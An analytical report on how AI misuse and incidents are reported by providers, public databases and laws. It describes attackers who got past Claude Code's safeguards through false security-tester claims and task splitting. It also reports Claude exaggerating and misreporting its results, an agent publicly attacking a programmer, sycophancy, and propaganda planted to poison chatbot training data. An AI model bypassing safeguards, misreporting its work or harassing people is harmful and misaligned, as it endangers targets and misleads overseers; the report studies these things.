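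Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

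Google's threat researchers also publish their findings. In testimony to Congress, Royal Hansen (2025) described malware that calls a language model while it runs to write new malicious code. Until recently, Google had mostly seen state-backed hackers use AI for routine jobs such as research and troubleshooting.

Each company sees only the part of a campaign that touches its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported that hackers had used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a group it links to Russian espionage had used the same method and had used Claude to build and repair its tools. A reader needs both reports to follow the operation from the development of the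 tools to the delivery of malware to guests' phones.

API customers also appear in these reports, sometimes as victims. In one Anthropic case, criminals stole a company's AI API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key makes an attacker's traffic look like a paying customer's, and the customer may learn of the theft only from the bill.

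### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known campaign report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The users had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They had split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. This got them past the safeguards until the persistence of the activity triggered detection.

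Anthropic investigated for ten days and used Claude to help analyse the data. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

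The provider could not have determined the number of thefts from its logs alone. Only the targets could confirm what had been taken. Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so a provider that took this output at face value would have counted thefts that never happened.

During those ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told the same hearing as Hansen that Anthropic had also given its partners technical indicators, such as traces that help security teams recognise the same attackers. The published report contains no such indicators and doesn't name the victims, the authorities or the targets' countries. A government could learn from it that agencies in several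 countries had been targeted, but not whether its own were among them.

The public heard about the campaign on 13 November, roughly two months after Anthropic detected it. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify. Its letter draws on Anthropic's report and press coverage, and uses the word "reportedly" when describing the company's response. These lawmakers apparently had little information beyond what was already public, though other parts of the US government may have known much more by then.

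The warning could fill a gap for the victims, because only Anthropic could see the planning between scans. The scans themselves reached the targets' networks, and a scan normally leaves traces in the target's own logs. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, therefore goes too far in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* when he argues that the victims' security teams never saw the opening stages because these took place inside Anthropic's systems. Lee also notes that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which he considers quick for a company but slow against an attacker that works at machine speed.

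When only one company holds the evidence, its mistakes are also hard for others to correct. Anthropic first wrote in the shorter version of the report that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Lee's article on the December hearing still has the wrong figure and describes the targets as American.

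The case was also easier for Anthropic than most API cases would be, because the attackers used Anthropic's own tool. With no application builder in between, Anthropic could ban them without cutting off anyone else.

### Counts of bans, reports and requests

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* publish half-yearly figures, the latest of which are below. The figures for government requests to Anthropic come from its separate report on those requests. None of the figures separates API customers from people who use the companies' own apps.

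| What is counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | What one unit can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million (January–June 2026) | No total on its transparency page | One person, one of a spammer's many accounts, or a business with thousands of users |
| Child-safety reports | 15,079 (January–June 2026) | 126,597 (January–June 2026) | One report; several can concern the same user or image |
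| Government requests for account details | 20 (July–December 2025) | 620 (January–June 2026) | One request, for one or more accounts |
| Government requests for content | 2 (July–December 2025) | 146 (January–June 2026) | One request, for one or more accounts |
| Emergency requests from governments | 0 (July–December 2025) | 28 (January–June 2026) | One request, for one or more accounts |

Ban counts are the hardest of these to interpret. If Anthropic closed the Lisbon company's account, the count would rise by only one, though 2,000 patients a day would lose their chatbot. A single campaign can raise the count far more. In October 2026, OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to one attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

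The number of bans Anthropic reports has grown about tenfold in a year and a half, from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Part of the increase may come from a wider definition. The 2025 page refers only to breaches of the usage policy, while the current one adds breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. The share of banned users who appeal has hardly changed, at a little over 3%, but Anthropic reversed about 4% of appealed bans in late 2024 and nearly 11% in early 2026. It may be banning more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. In six months, 42,000 account holders got their access back, and any developers among them could have had products offline while they were banned.

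### Child-safety reports and the effect of better detection

American companies send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597.

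The number of reports rose 79-fold, from 947 to 75,027, but the number of images, videos and other items in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report contained more than three items in early 2024 and about one a year later, so a good part of the increase came from how OpenAI divided its material into reports. ChatGPT also gained users and features over that time, and a company with more users will find more abuse even if each user is no more likely to commit it.

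Better detection raises the count too. An earlier version of Anthropic's page mentions only *hash matching*, which compares uploaded files with a list of known abuse images. By the next version, Anthropic had added classifiers that can recognise images not on the list. The classifiers produced 2,018 of its reports in the first half of 2026, or 13%, for material that hash matching would have missed.

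The number of abusive accounts a company reports can rise even as abuse falls. Suppose 1,000 accounts abuse a service one year and the company catches 20% of them, or 200. The next year, only 800 accounts abuse it, but a better classifier catches half, or 400. To distinguish better detection from more abuse, a reader would need an estimate of the share the company catches, for instance from test cases its staff plant in the traffic. Anthropic's breakdown by detection method is a partial substitute, since the hash-matching figure can at least be compared over time.

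The companies' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic says its detection covers "first-party services", which could mean only its own apps or everything it sells directly rather than through Amazon or Google. Google publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but, according to Briefly, did not specify as of late 2025 how many involved AI.

### What governments asked for

Requests to OpenAI also rose, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, counting all three kinds in the table. Better detection by the company can't explain this rise, because the police decide when to ask. They may be investigating more crimes that involve ChatGPT, or they may have learned that chat histories exist and that a judge can order their disclosure.

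Companies don't always comply with requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for account details, but in only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in both of the content requests it received and in 7 of 20 requests for account details. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. US law lets an agency ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while the agency obtains a court order.

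Most cases like the clinic's would never appear in these numbers. Anthropic asks agencies to go directly to the customer where possible, so if a prosecutor got the chat from the Lisbon company, Anthropic's total would not change. The two content requests covered eight accounts, which could be eight individuals or eight businesses with many users each. The emergency figures count requests from governments, so they probably exclude warnings that Anthropic sends on its own initiative, like the one OpenAI might have sent before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

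The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires another set of reports, but these do not help with API traffic either. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, the company's own chat application, and describes how Anthropic removes illegal web links from search results there. It does not cover chatbots that others build on Claude.

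### Why accidents seldom appear

The teams that write campaign reports exist to catch wrongdoers. Anthropic describes its Threat Intelligence group as a dedicated team that investigates real cases of misuse. A hacker who keeps coming back leaves the team plenty of evidence. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over about a year, and summarised the activity on each. It would struggle to produce a similar analysis of patients who received bad advice.

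Commercial interests probably also affect what providers publish. Exposing a spy ring makes a provider look vigilant, but reporting that a clinic's chatbot told a patient with a heart attack to wait would embarrass a paying customer and might supply evidence for a lawsuit against both of them. The provider may also have promised the customer confidentiality.

When Anthropic launched its transparency pages, it chose to publish the numbers of bans, appeals, reversed bans, reports to NCMEC and government requests. These statistics also track what companies, users and governments did about problems, and none of them measures how many people were hurt.

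Providers sometimes publish accounts of accidents, but usually when the fault is in their own model and many people have already noticed it. OpenAI published one about the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, but in the case of the Kumma toy bear it only confirmed that it had suspended the toy's maker.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared incident reporting at eight AI companies, listing evidence without giving grades. For all five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the entry on frameworks for reporting serious incidents reads "No information found".

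| Company | Public reports on misuse of its AI models | Promise to notify a government about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Yes, to the US government if a model needs stronger protections than a set level |
| OpenAI | Regular | None found |
| Google DeepMind | One, from January 2025 | It "aims" to share information about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | None for its frontier models, though it reports on its social platforms | None found |
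| xAI | None found | None found |

For the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the indicator mainly cites their duty under Chinese law to report illegal content and misuse. This makes the comparison uneven, because American companies are measured by their own published commitments and Chinese companies by duties the state imposes on everybody. A legal duty is also no evidence that a company has ever filed a report.

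Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, in more practical detail than most Western companies offer in public. It reported that it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, ran at least one full emergency drill in the past year, and keeps a duty roster for nights and weekends. It also has contacts at government agencies that it can reach within 24 hours about specific risks such as biological or cyber threats. OpenAI described escalation thresholds, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model. These are plans for handling an emergency, and a company can handle one well without telling customers or the public that it occurred.

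Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. According to the institute, it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. It seems not to cover bad medical advice, even if models from three of the four companies gave it.

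The indicator predates California's reporting duty and the European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, so it is a better guide to what companies volunteered in 2025 than to what they must report now.

### The case for withholding detail

Companies have respectable reasons to publish little, and the strongest is privacy. OpenAI's policy (2026) allows governments to get user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, so it would be odd to disclose more to the public than to the police. Anthropic prefers to send agencies to the customer for a similar reason, that a business's data belongs to the business.

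Detail can also help attackers, because if a company explains exactly what gave a group away, the next group will avoid it. The Russian-linked hackers in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware, and to rebuild it if they did. Publishing technical indicators against such a group may help defenders for only a few days. Anthropic still published them in that report, though it had not in the espionage case, so it evidently thought that a few days were worth having, or that the indicators would also catch slower criminals.

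Antoniuk reported that in its October case OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, but did not identify the outlets. One had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Because OpenAI withheld the names, that outlet's readers have no way to find out that they were reading Iranian propaganda, and other researchers can't check OpenAI's conclusions. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, makes a related point about Anthropic's September report, that there are limits to what anyone can learn from threat intelligence a company generates about itself.

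The reasons for secrecy are much weaker for totals than for descriptions of individual incidents. Splitting the number of bans into API accounts and app accounts would not identify any customer or teach a hacker anything. Very small counts are more sensitive, because a count of one death in Portugal might identify the hospital. Providers could publish ranges for these, as Anthropic already does for secret US national security demands, where it reported only a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

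## What public incident databases record

Model providers rarely disclose accidents, so the public learns about them mostly from journalists. Four main projects collect this coverage and sort it into searchable entries: the AI Incident Database; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM); the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository; and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. If a model failed in Porto, an investigator could search these databases for its earlier failures elsewhere, provided the entries name the model.

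### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a published source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event or belongs with an existing entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate the allegations, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

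The database accepts near misses if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. It could therefore include the case of the nurse who read the chat and phoned the patient in time, which nobody has to report under the EU AI Act. If the patient had ignored the bad advice, editors would usually classify the case as a product error or an *issue*, their category for hazards that have not yet led to a qualifying event.

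According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM relies on software to select, label and summarise news events. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The software then labels each article separately and gives the event the most common label. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. The OECD puts the output at around 10 entries a day in one passage and 30 in another.

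The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions and reviews them before publication, but it covers controversies as well as incidents. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires an event to have become public and to have caused or potentially caused harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports entries on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos as training data and on scientific papers with AI-written introductions. Neither would clearly count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

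The MIT tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by risk, cause and severity. Mylius (2025) presented this approach as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the labels in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched or beat that low score.

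After the team rewrote part of the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, was tested again. On all five sets of labels, it agreed with the reviewers' final labels at least as well as the reviewers had first agreed with each other. But the team had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates how well the model would label new ones. The team plans a larger study and will hold some incidents back for checking.

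| Database | Where entries come from | Who classifies them | What qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm | About 1,600 incidents |
| OECD AIM | News through Event Registry | Language models | Actual harm, or plausible harm as a hazard | About 14,557 incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions and media reports | Human reviewers | Incidents and controversies, including potential harm | 905 in May 2024 |
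| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | Same as the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the figure of 1,600, and the OECD's search page gives the count for AIM. AIM is about nine times as large, partly because it adds entries automatically and includes hazards. It also sometimes has several entries for one event.

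### Where the model provider would appear

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". In the Porto case, the clinic would be the deployer. Its guide defines a developer as anyone who built, trained or supplied the AI technology, so both the American model provider and the Lisbon company would be listed as developers. The language model has no field of its own and would be listed with the chatbot under implicated systems. A complete entry could therefore name every company and product without showing which company made which part.

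Editors may name a developer only if a source does. Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing that a system comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because of its style or because their models are common. The rule is sensible, but an entry on the clinic's chatbot would probably leave out the model provider, because the news report behind it would probably not name one.

AIAAIC has fields for the developer, deployer and system name. It also records the country and sector, which the AI Incident Database does not. AIM's entries on the Kumma teddy bear have no visible field for a developer, deployer or model, so those names appear only if the software includes them in the summary.

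The OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset and colleagues set out, could improve on existing incident databases. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of which are mandatory. The OECD began with 88 criteria, drawn from its AI classification system, its product recalls portal, its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Database, and cut the list after feedback from policymakers and experts.

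Sidhu and colleagues compared the framework with other reporting forms and found that it records how the system was used, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it. Reporters can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

The question about interacting systems is probably the best place to record a foreign model behind a local product. The Lisbon company could list its chatbot and the American model separately, then explain under the model-level question that the same prompt gave no bad answers on a newer version. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has no equivalent field. But reporters can't record the model in the framework if they don't know which one was involved, and the clinic might not know. AIM already uses some of the framework's criteria, such as country,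 industry and affected groups, but fills them in from news articles. It records the country where the event occurred, which for the clinic would be Portugal. The OECD is still developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

### Four entries on one teddy bear

The Kumma bear is an easy case for these databases because the press covered it heavily and reporters asked about the model. The AI Incident Database has one entry on it and AIM has three, but AIAAIC seems to have no page on it.

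| Entry | Date | Companies named | Model named | Harm described | Later events in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 1277 | 21 November 2025 | FoloToy, OpenAI, Miko, Character.AI, Meta | "OpenAI models" | Sexual content, advice on suicide, manipulative messages, exposed data | None |
| AIM, first entry | 13 November 2025 | None | None | Advice on matches and knives, adult topics, data collection | None |
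| AIM, second entry | 15 November 2025 | FoloToy | GPT-4o | Instructions for lighting matches, adult topics | Sales pause and safety review |
| AIM, third entry | 1 December 2025 | None | GPT-4o | Sexual content, dangerous advice, privacy violations | None |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1277* combines Kumma with Miko 3, a toy robot from another company, and with chatbots from Character.AI. It lists the same ten names as both developers and deployers, including Kumma and "Large language models". Meta is also listed, but the description doesn't explain why. Atherton and McGregor's guide treats product names in a company field as a high-priority error in old entries, so editors may still correct this entry.

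The entry's date is eight days after PIRG published its test and a week after OpenAI's suspension became public. The guide recommends using the date of the event itself. The entry now has five sources, but it once had only The Washington Post's *A teddy bear powered by AI told safety testers about knives* (2025), and an editor may have taken the date from that article.

The entry for Incident 1277 also leaves out Mistral, although the database's archive holds a copy of Futurism's *AI-Powered Toys Caught Telling 5-Year-Olds How to Find Knives* (2025), which attributes the match instructions to a Mistral model. Nobody has attached that article to the incident.

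AIM's second entry, the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), wrongly attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o. AIM writes each summary when it adds the entry, so later, better articles do not change it. An investigator who relied on this summary would test the wrong company's model.

All three AIM entries classify the case as an incident, although PIRG's findings amount only to a hazard under the OECD's own definition. The OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025) treats the harm as real because the toy gave such answers "during testing". AIM's labels for individual articles are also inconsistent. In the first entry, the OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025), two local television stories from 14 November have opposite labels. AIM classified KOIN's story as a hazard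 because it reported no actual harm, and KPTV's as an incident because of what the toys had said.

Reports were added to that first entry for a month. They include a Fox News story about Kumma's return to sale and coverage of separate December tests in which toys repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. None of the four summaries mentions Singapore, where FoloToy is based.

Incident 1277 is labeled under MIT's taxonomy as exposure to toxic content, caused by AI, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. These labels are broadly right, but they would fit almost any chatbot that said something unsuitable to a child. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as the data attached to each one. By that standard, a toy maker choosing a model would learn little from any of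 the four entries.

### Who submits entries, and from where

Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository as of 5 May 2024, and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. Both rely on volunteers and offer no incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. One of them, Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, had submitted 149. Such a small group can apply the rules consistently, but the collection will reflect what those few people read.

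Public incident databases draw mostly on large English-language outlets. In one database, The Guardian had supplied 143 reports, The Verge 95 and The New York Times 94, and the next five sources were also American or British news organisations. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 424 (46.9%) were listed under the United States alone, compared with 59 under the United Kingdom and 21 under India, which has about four times as many people as the United States.

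Some of that difference may be real, since American companies make many of the best-known AI products. The difference is also hard to interpret because the country field, as Agarwal and Nene describe it, can record an incident's geographic origin, its main extent or both. If an American model harmed a patient in Portugal, one reviewer might list the United States and another Portugal.

Their figures are over two years old and don't cover AIM, which draws on a much wider range of news and selects articles for a summary partly by the outlets' standing in their own countries. But AIM still requires a news article. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. An injury at a private clinic in Porto that never reached a newspaper would be hard to find in any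 of the four databases.

### Why the entries cannot give a rate of harm

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of uses as well as a count of harms. The AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No database has a similar figure for chatbot conversations. The model provider knows how many calls an application makes, and its builder knows how many people use it, but neither normally publishes these figures for individual products.

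Even a count of uses would not be enough, because only some harms reach a database. The number of entries is roughly

*entries = uses × harm per use × share of harms that get an entry*

Suppose a medical chatbot has 60 million conversations in a year and 6 entries in a public incident database, while a talking toy has 2 million conversations and 2 entries. The chatbot has more entries, but the toy has ten times as many per conversation. Suppose also that reporters favor stories about dangerous toys, so one in ten of the toy's harms gets an entry, compared with one in a hundred of the chatbot's. The true totals are 20 harms for the toy and 600 for the chatbot, so both products cause one harm per 100,000 conversations.

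The same problem affects trends. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. It attributed part of the rise to more media attention. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither shows whether a typical use of AI has become safer, because neither accounts for the number of uses.

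Entry counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies. A company with many products will tend to have more entries, and its total can change when editors merge duplicate names, even if no new incident has occurred.

### One fault in many products

Suppose a language model tends to tell patients with chest pain to wait, and clinics in Porto, Hanoi and Bengaluru each use it in a chatbot with a different name. A patient at each clinic has a heart attack, and three local newspapers report the cases without naming the model. If anyone submitted the articles to the AI Incident Database, it would probably list them as three unconnected incidents.

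If the articles had named the model, an editor could instead have grouped the second and third cases as *variants* of the first. A variant must involve the same system, a similar cause and similar harm, and the guide advises against using the category when the system is unknown. The same three heart attacks could count as three incidents, as one, or, if no newspaper covers them, as none. If a researcher then tested the chatbots and published only the failure rate, the guide would treat the study as an issue because it reports a pattern without identifying individual events.

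Sidhu and colleagues leave open how such harm should be counted. A sensible solution would be to keep one entry per injury and link each entry to the exact model version, so that readers could count either injuries or faults. The AI Incident Database has tags for models, but they are too broad for this. Its "OpenAI models" tag covers both Kumma and a Chinese surveillance campaign. The campaign's operators reportedly used OpenAI's technology to debug their code, but the surveillance tool itself was believed to run on Meta's Llama.

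AIM groups entries by how similar their summaries are, and a language model makes the final decision. It normally collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A hospital's review often takes longer than four days, so a first article about an unexplained death and a second that blames the chatbot could end up in separate entries.

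### What public entries offer that confidential reports do not

Despite these faults, public databases let a regulator in Lisbon read about a product in Singapore without a treaty, a court order or the cooperation of either company. The same regulator might never see a confidential report filed in California. Public databases also cover companies with no duty to report, such as FoloToy, and prospective buyers can find its Kumma bear named in two of them.

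Injured people and their families can also use public incident databases. For example, a patient's daughter could report her mother's heart attack without showing that it met a legal threshold or knowing which company made the model. She would need a published source, but the AI Incident Database accepts a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. An editor could add the model's name later if a lawsuit revealed it.

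Researchers can also download the AI Incident Database and reuse it, as the MIT team did. Because the entries are public, outsiders can find mistakes in them. For example, anyone who compares AIM's summary with PIRG's report can see that the summary wrongly attributes an answer to GPT-4o. The answer, which told a teddy bear's owner how to light a match, came from Mistral's model. If a confidential report contained the same mistake, Mistral might never learn what its model had said.

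## What the reporting rules miss, and how other industries handle it

Public databases record an incident only if somebody writes about it. Reporting laws don't depend on press coverage, but each has a trigger, the legal test that makes an event reportable. A trigger that depends on facts companies can't observe will miss incidents. To look for such gaps, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten known incidents against their own criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, and described four recurring weaknesses in current rules. Other industries have dealt with similar problems for decades, but according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), nobody has systematically applied their lessons to AI.

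### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The criteria are meant to show when an AI incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other fields. They dropped intent, for example, because investigators rarely know it early on. The criteria that remained form a sequence:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard the incident.
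2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even without known harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
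6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can have one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

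| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
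| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the threshold, but a warning sign |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI did not warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | AI not considered a cause |
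| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, lasting damage |
| A Russian network planted propaganda for chatbots to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, lasting damage |

Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out. Some of these results are debatable. Gomez and colleagues treated ChatGPT in the Tumbler Ridge case as a possible way to detect the danger, not as a cause of it. If Mother Jones was right that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards, AI may have been part of the cause. The espionage campaign escalated immediately, although none of the three conditions in criterion 3 clearly covers it.

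A bigger problem is that two of the five escalations, the deepfake and psychological harm cases, seem to rest more on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe than on the written criteria. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated because the combined harm was severe enough, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale they used, and that the scale has no way to add categories together.

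The test can't show how often reporting rules fail. The same team wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results, and had no outside answers to check them against. The team acknowledges that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. All ten incidents were already known, so the test provides little evidence about harm that nobody noticed. The test also includes no routine complaints, which would have shown how many false alarms the criteria produce.

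In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) compared the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 with their own criteria, but did not test the laws on the ten cases. Their case for the four weaknesses therefore rests mostly on the laws' wording, which anyone can check.

### Triggers that wait for harm

Most AI reporting duties begin only after somebody has been hurt. A developer may discover that its model's weights were stolen but never learn how they were used. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result.

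Gomez and colleagues write that a weight theft must cause death, bodily injury or property damage before it counts under SB 53, but that wording matches the State of California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which is part of the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty has its own definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which counts a weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The reporting trigger is therefore narrower than Gomez and colleagues thought, which strengthens their criticism.

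They also consider California's clause on models that deceive their developers the only current reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. They overlook the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which gives providers five days to report leaks of model weights, although the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident still requires harm.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations provide the model for an earlier trigger. A country must notify the WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza, so its health ministry doesn't have to decide whether the case is serious enough to report.

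A similar list for AI would work well for stolen weights, because a theft is a definite event. It would work less well for help with weapons. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no test can confirm that a chatbot's answer brought someone closer to making a nerve agent. A company that reported every suspicious chemistry question would send mostly false alarms. Loss of control is also hard to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

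The WHO also receives its notifications from governments, while an AI list would depend on companies reporting their own failures. Bad medical advice would probably not be on the list, so the list would not help the patient in Porto.

### Cases judged one at a time

Some incidents are minor individually but serious in total. At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but millions of them at level 4 or 5. They argue that the AI Act and SB 53 assess incidents separately and so miss the cumulative harm.

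The AI Act has one concept that covers many victims at once, the widespread infringement. Its definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance, can include the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at the same time, even if the practice is only likely to cause harm. But three clinics that bought chatbots from three different builders would be dealing with three operators, even if every chatbot used the same model.

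The Code of Practice lets a model provider put several similar serious incidents in one report, but this provision doesn't make a group of smaller incidents reportable.

EU financial law does exactly that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to report major computer failures, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which failures are major. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

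- they have happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the threshold for a major incident

The company then reports recurring incidents in aggregated form, under the European Commission's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). The Commission's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) applies a similar rule outside banking, in EU cybersecurity law.

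DORA's rule works because a bank can see all its own failures. Suppose a language model gives dangerously reassuring answers to three patients at each of 12 clinics within six months, and each clinic's chatbot comes from a different builder. Under a similar rule, each builder would group only its own three cases, so nobody would group all 36. The model provider has the traffic from all 12 chatbots but doesn't know that any patients were harmed.

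Finding a shared cause is also harder for AI incidents than in banking, where engineers can often trace two failed payments to the same server. To show that two chatbots failed because of the same model, an investigator would need both prompts, the exact model version and a set of replays.

### Thresholds nobody can measure

Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer could apply that test only after listing all the obligations, working out what breaches each one, and finding signs of a breach in its own data. They also argue that developers have no measurable standard for "serious harm to a person's health".

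The health test seems less of a problem than has been suggested. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a hospital stay is enough to meet it, and a clinic can easily check for one. A model provider can't, so it can't apply the test even though the threshold is clear.

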